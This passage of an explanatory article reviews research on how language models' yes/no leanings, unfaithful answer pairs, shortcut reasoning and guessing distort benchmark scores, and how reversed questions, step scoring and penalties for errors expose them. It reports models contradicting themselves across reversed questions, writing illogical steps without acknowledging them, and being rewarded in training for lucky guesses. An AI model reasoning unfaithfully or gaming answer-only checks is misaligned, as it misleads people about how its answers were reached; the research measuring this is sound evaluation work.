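The paper argues that this is well below the rates behind its conclusions, which is true for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2%. If 2% of all pairs are ambiguous, that is about 97 pairs. DeepSeek R1 had only about 18 unfaithful pairs, so ambiguity could in principle account for all of them. One of the paper's examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens concerns the area of the city of Mérida, which is 27 square kilometers according to the Spanish Wikipedia and 59 according to the English one.

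Two other checks reduce this concern for the models with high rates. For the first, the researchers wrote 2,650 new question pairs comparing the latitudes of places with nearly the same longitude, or the longitudes of places with nearly the same latitude, so that the places differed mainly in the direction being compared. GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9.06% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 4.72%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 0%. The second check let models answer "N/A" if neither yes nor no was clearly right. GPT-4o-mini's rate barely changed, at 12.81%, but ChatGPT-4o's fell from 0.49% to 0.06%.

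### Thresholds and luck

Arcuschin and colleagues chose the 50-point and five-point thresholds, so they tested 20 combinations of stricter and looser ones. In the combinations they printed, GPT-4o-mini's rate ranged from 9.1% to 18.1% and was always far above the rates of the best models. Their figures show a few changes in the ranking of the models, although they state that it never changed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a higher rate than Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 40-point threshold but a lower one with a 60-point threshold.

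Chance is another possible cause. Suppose a model guesses on both questions, answering yes 55% of the time. It will give at least 15 yeses in 20 responses for about 5.5% of pairs, and these pairs would meet all three conditions even though the model has no fixed answer to them.

Collecting more responses should expose such cases. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified. They also recalculated every model's rate from only five responses per question. This would raise the guessing model's rate from 5.5% to about 10%, but GPT-4o-mini's rate fell slightly, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Most of the contradictions are therefore stable responses to particular questions.

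The choice of judge also made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reread the final answers from three models and agreed with the original judge 99.3% of the time. However, the table for this check gives GPT-4o-mini a rate of 32.3% with both judges, more than double the main result, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What a low rate means for a benchmark score

In an unfaithful pair, accuracy on the favored question is 25 to 50 points higher than the average for the pair. If a benchmark asked only the favored question from every pair, the unfaithful pairs would raise GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.4 to 6.7 points compared with its score on both versions, and DeepSeek R1's by less than 0.2 points. A fixed answer to particular questions can therefore explain very little of a thinking model's score on comparison questions like these.

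Smaller leanings don't show up in the rate. A model whose accuracy differed by 40 points within every pair would have a rate of zero, but a one-sided benchmark would overstate its accuracy by 20 points. This doesn't seem to have happened with DeepSeek R1, whose rate was still only 0.4% when the researchers lowered the threshold to 40 points.

A low rate doesn't mean a model is accurate, either. A model that consistently treats Lota as larger than Buffalo gets all four questions in the first table wrong without contradicting itself. Models can also avoid contradictions by not answering. With up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one response without a clear answer on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs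 at the higher limit involved questions the model had sometimes declined to answer at the lower one. Ordinary benchmark grading would reward the model for guessing more at the higher limit.

Models can also give correct answers with bad reasoning when the answers are hard to guess. In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues used problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, after removing those with easily guessed answers, including yes/no questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking solved 69 of the remaining 215 problems, and 13 of these solutions contained a clearly illogical step that was not acknowledged in the text. With extended thinking, it solved 114, and five of those solutions contained such a step.

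Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the reversed-pair test on models released in 2026. The researchers left out OpenAI's thinking models because the company doesn't publish their reasoning. But the three conditions can be checked from final answers alone, so others could apply them to models whose reasoning is hidden.

Reversal is less useful for StrategyQA because many of its questions don't make a comparison that can be reversed. For example, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has no reversed version that must have the opposite answer. The last step of the Black Sea question can be reversed, because it asks which of two depths is smaller.

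## Separating a leaning towards yes or no from competence, 2025–2026

When questions can't be reversed, researchers can still detect an answer prior by changing how they ask for the answer. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with legal texts, moral dilemmas and short logic problems.

### Legal questions with and without "yes" and "no"

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. "Is the weather good?" can get more favorable answers than "Is the weather good or bad?" Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias and estimate it at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models behave the same way.

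Five models answered about 7,600 questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish, each in five wordings. The neutral wording is "What kind of clause is this?", with two possible answers, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four turn the first option into a yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A model with acquiescence bias should answer yes more often than it chooses the first option in the neutral wording.

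In English, the opposite happened. The table adds up Braun's results for the seven English tasks, which have 3,394 questions:

| Model | Chose the second option, neutral wording | Said "no", yes/no wording | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 61% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 84% | 82% |
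| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 68% | 81% |

The correct answer is no for 50.5% of these questions, so all five models had chosen the first option too often in the neutral wording. The yes/no wording partly corrected this, and accuracy rose by 12 to 22 points in four of the five models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma still answered yes more often than was correct, so Braun's conclusion that the models are biased towards answering "no" fits only the other three.

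The neutral wording may have caused part of the problem. One task, which makes up over a third of the English questions, asks whether a contract clause caps a party's liability. Its neutral answers are "Cap" and "Uncapped", which don't fit clauses about other subjects well. Mistral answered "Cap" every time, and GPT-4o did so for all but 20 clauses.

To show that the models favored the word "no" rather than disagreement, Braun relies on the "Do you disagree" wording, where "no" means agreement. Four of the five models answered "no" to this wording more often than they chose the second option in the neutral wording. A more direct test is to compare it with "Do you agree", since a consistent model should answer "yes" to exactly one of the two, giving 3,394 "yes" answers in total. In Braun's main table, GPT-4o gave 3,335 and the other four gave between 4,076 and 4,414, so those four leaned towards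 "yes". However, the text implies that the same numbers in the appendix count "no" answers, so the counts need checking against the responses Braun has released.

Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, but one German result shows how a leaning towards no can inflate accuracy. Only 37 of the 755 German clauses are labeled void, so always answering no would score 95%. When the question changed from a choice between two labels to "Is the clause void?", the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43% to 92%. But the model identified only four of the 37 void clauses, down from 26, and its balanced accuracy fell from 56% to 53%.

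Braun tested only one prompt for each wording, and all the texts came from legal documents. The yes/no prompts always listed "Yes" before "No", so a bias towards the last option would look the same as a bias towards the word "no".

### Splitting the pull into word and position

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, also varied the answer order. The study covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning they allow. It uses 20 moral dilemmas, but the main results exclude two veterinary ones that several models refused to answer. A typical question describes a dilemma and asks whether the model approves of a certain action, with instructions to answer only yes or no.

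A model might answer "no" because it is biased towards the word "no", the last option listed, or the negative verdict. If the question ends "answer yes or no", all three biases lead to the same answer, so repeating the question doesn't help distinguish them.

Huang therefore asks each question with "approve" and with "oppose", and prints the answers in both orders. A model that treats the two verbs as opposites should say yes to one and no to the other. In terms of how often the model says yes, its leaning is

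*d* = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

This is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always says no and +1 for one that always says yes. Random guessing also gives 0. Calculating *d* separately for the two printed orders allows it to be split:

word = ½ (*d* with yes first + *d* with no first)

position = ½ (*d* with yes first − *d* with no first)

When "yes" is printed first, the two parts add up to *d*, the leaning that a test using only the usual order would measure. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, *d* is −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from position. The formula implies that printing "no" first would reduce the leaning to −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. With "yes" first, the model said no to nearly everything, so it neither approved of the actions nor opposed them.

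A person with no strong view might reasonably answer that way too. Huang acknowledges that the method assumes "approve" and "oppose" are opposites, but gives two reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the result. First, the pull towards "no" mostly disappears when arbitrary labels replace the words "yes" and "no". Second, the ratings OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave on numerical scales were close to neutral for 17 of the 18 dilemmas, but the model had almost no pull towards "no".

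### Using letters to isolate the verdict

The word component still combines two things, because "no" is both a word and a negative verdict. To separate them, Huang tells the model to answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Swapping the verb, the meanings of the letters and their printed order gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels out any preference for one letter or position and leaves the preference for a verdict. The result is on the same scale from −1 to +1, and a positive number means the model prefers whichever letter stands for yes.

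| Model, with reasoning off | Total leaning, yes/no questions | From the word | From position | Towards the affirmative verdict, letter questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

(The Haiku figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

The two Claude models barely lean towards either verdict when they answer with letters, so their "no" answers to the yes/no questions don't reflect a tendency to reject things. However, Sonnet 4.5 chose one of the two letters about 70% of the time, regardless of which verdict it stood for.

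GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looks nearly unbiased on the yes/no questions. When it answered with letters instead, it chose the letter that meant yes about 71% of the time, whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". A test that only balanced the verbs and the order of "yes" and "no" would have missed this leaning. It isn't clear why the two formats differ. The words "yes" and "no" might cancel the leaning, or answering in letters might create it.

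This leaning also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test, rewriting each question in full to ask about the opposite course of action instead of changing only the verb. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which could be due to chance, while its pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's total barely changed, at −0.96.

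The Sonnet 4.5 figures are based on incomplete data. About 19% of its yes/no answers were unreadable, and each comparison needs four readable answers, so 42.6% of the comparisons were complete. This is close to the 43% (0.81⁴) expected if unreadable answers occurred at random. For the letter questions, only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had enough readable answers. A pull as large as −0.91 is unlikely to disappear with complete data, but its exact size is uncertain.

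The first version of the paper tested fewer models and concluded that the effect of the verdict was about zero for every leading model. The later version tested more recent models and found that the effect was largest in some of the newest ones.

These results show that the format of a question can change a model's answer even when the content stays the same. They do not show that a benchmark score is too high, because moral dilemmas have no answer key.

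### Why easy questions hide a leaning

A leaning matters most when a model is undecided. Huang had each model rate the actions on numerical scales and used the ratings to calculate its stance *θ*, from −1 (firmly against the action) to +1 (firmly for it). The model's answers to paired yes/no questions should then follow

P(favors the action) = σ((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The sign is plus if "yes" favors the action and minus if "no" does. The number *m* is the model's susceptibility to the format, and *s* measures how gradually its answers change as its stance changes.

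Suppose *m* is −0.2 and *s* is 0.2. If the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), it favors the action 27% of the time when that requires a yes and 73% of the time when it requires a no. If it strongly supports the action (*θ* = 0.8), it does so 95% and 99% of the time, respectively. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to four.

A small average leaning can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on nearly every dilemma and still had almost no leaning, which is good evidence that the format affects it little. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average leaning, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest two large pulls in opposite directions.

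A model's preference for yes or no should also be easier to see on harder factual questions, because a model that knows most of the answers on an easy benchmark has few chances to show one. Huang's formula is less well tested as a way to predict individual answers. Huang used values from the original dilemmas to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new ones. The average leanings were close to the predictions, but the predictions for single dilemmas were poor.

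### The competence floor

The questions in the third study do have correct answers. This study is the benchmark on reasoning with words like "probably" and "might" that found extreme answer priors in some newer models. Released in July 2026, it tested 29 models on 14,320 short questions. In one type of question, the premise is that Savir must be at a party, and the model has to judge whether Savir is probably there. That inference is valid, but it wouldn't be if the premise were only that Savir *might* be there.

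Each inference appears in both affirmative questions ("Is it true that…?") and negated ones ("Is it false that…?"). This gives four groups, two with the correct answer yes and two with the correct answer no. The accuracies below are for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model:

| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | Correct answer yes: 99.7% | Correct answer no: 16.0% |
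| Invalid inference | Correct answer no: 3.0% | Correct answer yes: 87.8% |

The researchers average the two yes groups and the two no groups. The lower average is the competence floor, and the difference between the two is the bias:

bias = accuracy when yes is correct − accuracy when no is correct

For Qwen3 0.6B, the accuracies are (0.997 + 0.878)/2, or about 0.938, and (0.160 + 0.030)/2, or 0.095. Its bias is therefore +0.84 and its floor is 0.095. Its overall accuracy of 54.8% comes almost entirely from saying yes, although it looks slightly better than chance. The floor would be zero for a model that always gave the same answer and 0.5 for one that flipped a coin.

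| Model | Overall accuracy | When yes is correct | When no is correct | Bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 67% | 87% | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 74% | 64% | +0.10 | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 57% | 82% | −0.25 | 0.570 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 52% | 53% | −0.02 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 46% | 80% | −0.34 | 0.455 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 60.7% | 29% | 89% | −0.60 | 0.287 |
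| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.6% | 95% | 22% | +0.73 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 94% | 10% | +0.84 | 0.095 |

Gemma 3 12B and Granite 3.2 8B have almost the same overall accuracy, but Gemma's floor is nearly twice as high. Only nine of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, and the highest is 0.675.

A model with a floor below 0.5 can still have some ability, because both a leaning towards yes or no and a lack of knowledge can lower the floor. GPT-5.4-mini's floor is below 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is 63%, so it can tell yes cases from no cases to some extent. Balanced accuracy is above 50% for 23 of the 29 models and above 55% for 15. The figure of nine out of 29 includes only models that do better than a coin on both kinds of question, so it understates how many have any ability at the task.

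The choice of inferences made little difference. Some of the valid ones rest on assumptions that a careful reasoner could dispute, but when the researchers kept only the least controversial ones, ten models had a floor above 0.5 instead of nine.

### Questions with "not"

Accuracy depended heavily on how the question expressed negation. These averages cover all 29 models:

| Question form | Affirmative | Negated |
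|---|---|---|
| Is it true / false that…? | 71.0% | 58.4% |
| Is it probable / not probable that…? | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Is it correct / incorrect that…? | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Is it valid / invalid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| Does it follow / not follow that…? | 67.7% | 29.2% |

The affirmative forms are within four points of each other, while the negated forms span 29 points. To find out why, the researchers replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

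Such low scores suggest that the models interpreted the question differently from the answer key. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" to seek agreement, like "Isn't it correct…?" Someone who reads it that way and thinks Savir will be there answers yes, but the key counts no as correct. If answers were scored by that reading, Sonnet 4.6 would get 82.5%, which is better than it did with "incorrect" and "invalid". The average for all models would be up to 66%, close to their scores on the affirmative questions. Most of the drop is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. The researchers acknowledge the ambiguity.

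Negated wording isn't the main reason so many models have low floors. The main results leave out the "not correct" and "not valid" questions, though they include "Does it not follow". When the researchers calculated the floor from affirmative questions alone, only ten models had floors above 0.5, and Qwen3 0.6B's was 0.03.

Negation accounts for much of the weakness of the best models. On affirmative questions alone, Gemma 4 31B's floor rises from 0.675 to 0.977 and Opus 4.7's from 0.570 to 0.870. Opus 4.7's apparent leaning towards no also disappears, with its bias going from −0.25 to +0.02. A single bias figure can therefore reflect both a preference for the word yes or no and trouble interpreting a certain kind of question.

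Other changes in wording had smaller effects on average, but large effects on some models. One invalid inference concludes that two things are probably both true because each is probably true. Qwen3 14B always rejected it when the premises described two people at one event, but only 4% of the time when they described one person doing two things. The same change lowered Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate from 96.5% to 56.5%.

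### Would reasoning remove the leaning?

The researchers had the 29 models answer without a chain of thought where possible. They turned off the thinking mode of Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 and set OpenAI's GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level. The results therefore reflect immediate answers, so models that normally reason first may do much better. This is a particular concern for DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model whose 7-billion-parameter version gave no clear yes or no to 61.5% of the questions. The researchers counted those responses as wrong.

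Other studies give mixed evidence about what reasoning would change. In Huang's tests, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's total leaning 0.70 closer to zero and Haiku 4.5's 0.31 closer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest level of reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position but not the effect of the word. GPT-5.6-Luna's total leaning on yes/no questions stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning level, while its hidden leaning towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22.

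Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that chain-of-thought prompting tended to strengthen a leaning towards no on yes/no questions that test models' knowledge. Models tended to answer no when they lacked the relevant knowledge. This may be why chain of thought didn't help, since written reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Providing relevant context or allowing "I don't know" as an answer generally weakened the leaning.

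Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, GPT-5.6-Luna produced no reasoning on 60.5% of Huang's questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none on 96.5%. Researchers who compare answers with and without reasoning need to check how much reasoning the model wrote.

### Which way models lean

All three studies found that changing the format can alter a model's answers even when the underlying question stays the same. They don't support a general rule about which way the answers shift.

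Several earlier results suggested that models lean towards no. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) reports this leaning on reasoning tasks converted into yes/no questions. Bhatt and Ivanova's work on calibration also found a moderate leaning towards no on yes/no datasets in every model they tested, though it was usually weaker in larger and instruction-trained versions.

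On the inference benchmark, though, 15 models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no, a few only slightly. These questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so a habit of saying no when facts are missing should matter less. Models in the same family also leaned in opposite directions. Qwen3's bias was +0.84 with 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 with 4 billion, +0.28 with 8 billion and −0.39 with 14 billion. Larger Qwen3 models generally leaned less, but among the three DeepSeek-R1 models the smallest leaned least.

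The direction of the bias can change within one model. On Braun's yes/no questions, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards yes in English (a bias of about +0.19) and strongly towards no in German (−0.85). The subject and the prompt also changed with the language, so language may not be the cause.

The effect of a leaning on a benchmark score depends on *p*, the base rate of yes answers:

accuracy = balanced accuracy + (*p* − ½) × bias

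If Qwen3 0.6B kept its separate accuracies on yes-correct and no-correct questions from the inference benchmark, it would score about 62% on BoolQ, where 62.2% of the correct answers are yes, and 48% on StrategyQA's test questions, where 46.1% are. The 14-point difference would come entirely from the mix of correct answers. Actual scores would probably differ from these figures, because a model's leaning often changes between datasets.

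## Asking for the steps or an open answer, 2022–2026

Each StrategyQA question is decided by a single word, so a model's bias towards yes or no can change its score. Some benchmark designers have therefore asked models for more than a yes or no, such as the answers to intermediate steps, a choice among many options, or an answer in the model's own words. Others have changed the penalty for a wrong answer.

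### Scoring each step

StrategyQA's decompositions, which online workers wrote along with the questions, let a grader check the steps as well as the final answer. The Black Sea question asks whether sunlight can travel to the deepest part of the sea. Suppose three models show their steps:

| | Depth of the Black Sea | Reach of sunlight | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2,212 meters | 1,000 meters | No |
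| Model A | 2,200 meters | 1,000 meters | No |
| Model B | 300 meters | 100 meters | No |
| Model C | 2,212 meters | 200 meters | No |

All three earn the point if only the final answer counts. Checking the steps shows that both of Model B's figures are badly wrong but happen to leave the comparison unchanged. It also shows that Model B compared its own figures correctly, so it lacks knowledge of the sea rather than the ability to compare depths.

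A grader must tolerate rounding to accept Model A's answer. Model C's answer is harder to grade because oceanographers often put the limit of significant light at about 200 meters, although a little can reach 1,000. A grader that required a strict match with the key would mark Model C wrong for using a different but reasonable definition.

### Right answers after a failed step

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, measured how often models answer a full question correctly after getting a part of it wrong. Their questions have open answers, not yes or no, and each combines two simpler questions. For example, "Which stadium does the team that claimed the 2006 NFC championship play in?" combines a question about which team won that American football title with "Where do the Seattle Seahawks play?"

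UnifiedQA and RAG were both trained on such questions. UnifiedQA answered using only what it had learned in training, while RAG also received passages that contained the answers to both parts, mixed with passages that didn't.

| | UnifiedQA | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| First part right | 32.9% | 58.7% |
| Second part right | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| Full question right | 33.3% | 60.3% |
| Full question right, when both parts were right | 85% | 88% |
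| Full question right, when only the second part was right | 46% | 75% |

If a model needed both parts, and success on each were independent, UnifiedQA would have answered only 16% of the full questions correctly and RAG 38%. The two successes probably aren't independent, but the last row shows directly that the models often didn't need the first part. On the stadium question, one model named the Indianapolis Colts as the champions but still gave Seattle's stadium as the answer.

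Jiang and colleagues attribute such cases to shortcuts. RAG's 75% partly reflects the test's design, since the passages contained the final answer and a model could look for any stadium they mentioned. Other cases look harmless. One question asks who led France "from 1979 until 2012", and its first part asks for the country's leaders in 2012. The model named only Nicolas Sarkozy, which counted as an error because François Hollande took office that year. But the answer to the full question was Sarkozy, so leaving out Hollande didn't affect it.

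Yes/no questions would hide more of these failures, because a lucky guess is so much likelier.

### Answering the steps separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested decomposition on StrategyQA itself. They used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and gave it 300 of the questions:

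| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 71% |
| Direct answer, with solved examples | 79% |
| Chain of thought | 87% |
| Model writes and answers simpler questions in one response | 88% |
| Model answers each simpler question in a separate prompt | 83% |

A score near 87% on 300 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so the ranking of the last three methods is uncertain. The eight-point gain from a chain of thought is larger than most gains other researchers have found on StrategyQA.

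With separate prompts, a model that sees only "What is the maximum depth of the Black Sea?" can't adjust the depth to suit an answer it already favors, the way Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to adjust the length of *The Great Hunt*. But the model sometimes wrote simpler questions that made no sense on their own.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then checked whether the final answers depended on the written steps. They averaged results over StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions from HotpotQA, and two multiple-choice benchmarks. When they put a mistake into one step and had the model continue from there, the final answer changed in 9.6% of cases for chain of thought, 28.7% for decomposition in one response and 33.6% for separate prompts. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3, 29.1 and 9.2 points respectively. Separate prompts did best on both tests, but decomposition in one response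 did worst when the user suggested a wrong answer.

The test with inserted mistakes probably understates how much models use their steps on yes/no questions. One of the paper's examples asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model gave the dates as 1996 and 2004. If 2004 were changed to 2007, the answer would still be yes, even if the model relied completely on the dates. Neither test checks whether the steps are true, so neither shows how many of the 88% were lucky.

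### When direct and step-by-step answers disagree

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six benchmarks that call for factual answers, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The benchmarks did not include StrategyQA. Each model was tested in three ways: it answered the question directly, answered a checked list of simpler questions in one response ("assisted"), or answered those simpler questions one at a time without seeing the original question.

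| Model | Benchmark | Direct | Assisted | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Bamboogle | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MuSiQue | 23.0% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Bamboogle | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | MuSiQue | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

The list of steps helped the weaker models much more than the strongest ones. On StrategyQA, such a list would also remove part of the task.

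If the list is equivalent to the original question, a model with stable knowledge should give the same answer each way. Disagreement suggests that the model is unsure of a fact or reached one answer by a shortcut. Madhwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's correct direct answers on MuSiQue agreed with its assisted answers 5.3 times as often as they disagreed. That ratio is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that gave the same answer both ways 84% of the time, whether right or wrong, would match it.

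A better measure is how well disagreement separates wrong direct answers from right ones. The researchers report this as the area under the curve (AUC), which equals balanced accuracy for a simple accept-or-reject rule. For GPT-5.1 it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the six benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement is a useful signal, but it misses errors that a model repeats and doesn't supply the right answer. In 67% of the disagreements that the researchers analyzed in the strongest models, both answers were wrong, so they have the model say "I don't know" when its answers differ.

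Agreement between a model's repeated answers would be weaker evidence of correctness on yes/no questions than on open ones. If a model could reliably answer 60% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, two attempts would agree on 80% of the questions, and one in eight of those shared answers would be wrong. With open answers, two independent guesses would rarely match. Agreement on yes/no questions would be even less informative if the model always guessed no, because its guesses would then always match.

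### Another route to the answer

Step scoring can penalize sound reasoning that differs from the expected steps. For the Aristotle question, the expected steps compare two dates. A model could instead answer that laptops need microchips and that ancient Greece had none. This reasoning is equally sound, but a grader looking for two dates would reject it.

The grader can allow for this by checking whether a model's steps are true and settle the question, whatever route they take. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counts a correct answer as a shortcut if the model replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or checking a remembered answer, but not merely because the method differs from the reference solution.

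These problems have open answers, but models still sometimes skipped the reasoning. A panel of language models judged that shortcuts produced between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct answers. In physics, the most common shortcut was to state a remembered formula instead of deriving it.

Some of the cases are debatable. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it replaces a derivation from number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves that the answer is correct. The model avoided the intended method without guessing. Whether it deserves the point depends on whether the benchmark is presented as a test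 of that method or just of the ability to solve the problem.

For StrategyQA, the broader standard seems right, because the annotated decomposition is only one worker's choice of strategy.

### Tasks with more possible answers

Another approach keeps a single final answer but makes it harder to guess. In BIG-Bench Hard, a popular collection of 23 reasoning tasks, eight tasks had two possible answers and another five had at most five possible answers. By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced every task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Random guessing scores 8.4% on average on the new tasks.

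They also removed some shortcuts. In the old task on geometric shapes, any drawing with three line commands was a triangle. In the task on logical expressions, a model could pass the expression to Python, so they replaced some "True" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

The sarcasm task extends pair scoring to groups of three. A model judges three online posts, each with a reply, and gets the point only if all three judgments are right, so random guessing succeeds one time in eight. GPT-4o scored 38.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 24.0%. If a model's three judgments are independent and equally accurate, these scores correspond to about 73% and 62% accuracy on single judgments.

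*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, bundles true/false statements in a similar way. The model must choose the correct combination of statements from 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Five statements give 32 combinations, so the chance of guessing the right one falls to 3.1%.

Some of the new tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard have a high chance score. On the causal reasoning task, guessing scores 38%, and the best models in the original experiments scored 54.5%, or 27% when rescaled so that chance is zero. The benchmark's main score reduces the effect of such tasks by using a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on a model's weakest results. Guessing scores 2.4% by that measure.

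In *ReSyn* (2026), a study of training methods, a program that always gave each task's most common answer scored higher overall than a model of roughly 7 billion parameters. The model was significantly better on only three of the 23 tasks.

### Yes/no questions as training data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the responses that earn a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess reinforces any faulty reasoning that came before it.

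According to the technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI excluded true/false and multiple-choice questions from the model's training because a model can guess the right answer without reasoning correctly. The developers also had a model guess the answers to other questions without reasoning, and removed any question it got right within eight tries. Random guessing would succeed within eight tries on 99.6% of yes/no questions and 90% of four-option questions.

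Guessing weakens the training signal but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Suppose sound reasoning always earns a reward of 1. Faulty reasoning earns almost nothing on an open question but ½ on average on a yes/no question, which roughly halves the gap between sound and faulty reasoning. Training would still favor sound reasoning on average, but it would also reward many bad responses. The report doesn't compare models trained with and without yes/no questions, so it is better evidence of the developers' judgment than of the size of the harm.

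Other developers try to keep the questions by rewriting them as open ones. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, filtered out more than 117,000 multiple-choice questions and added back 47,000 rewritten as open questions. *FEVO* (2025), which describes the training of a financial model, also converts choice questions, sometimes turning the options of one question into several open questions.

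### Credit for "I don't know"

A benchmark can also make guessing unprofitable by changing the points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *w* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − *w*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only if

*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays if *p* is above | Coin flip on a yes/no question | Random guess among four options |
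|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| ⅓ | 25% | +0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The old "right minus wrong" rule deducted one point per error, so a coin flip on a yes/no question earned zero points on average, and answering was better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above one half. Giving half a point for "I don't know" sets the same threshold without deductions. In general, if a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns *c* points and errors lose none, answering raises the expected score only when *p*, the probability of being right, is above *c*.

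Even with a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, always answering no on StrategyQA's test questions would score an average of 0.078 points per question (0.539 − 0.461), because no is the more common answer. The deduction would have to exceed about 1.17 points for this strategy to score below zero.

Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to reply "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" if they had no valid derivation. With the strictest version of this instruction, the models abstained on 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and wrong answers fell from 58.5% to 44.2%. The instruction would therefore lower the score by about eight points under ordinary grading, but raise it under any rule that deducted more than about 0.57 points per error.

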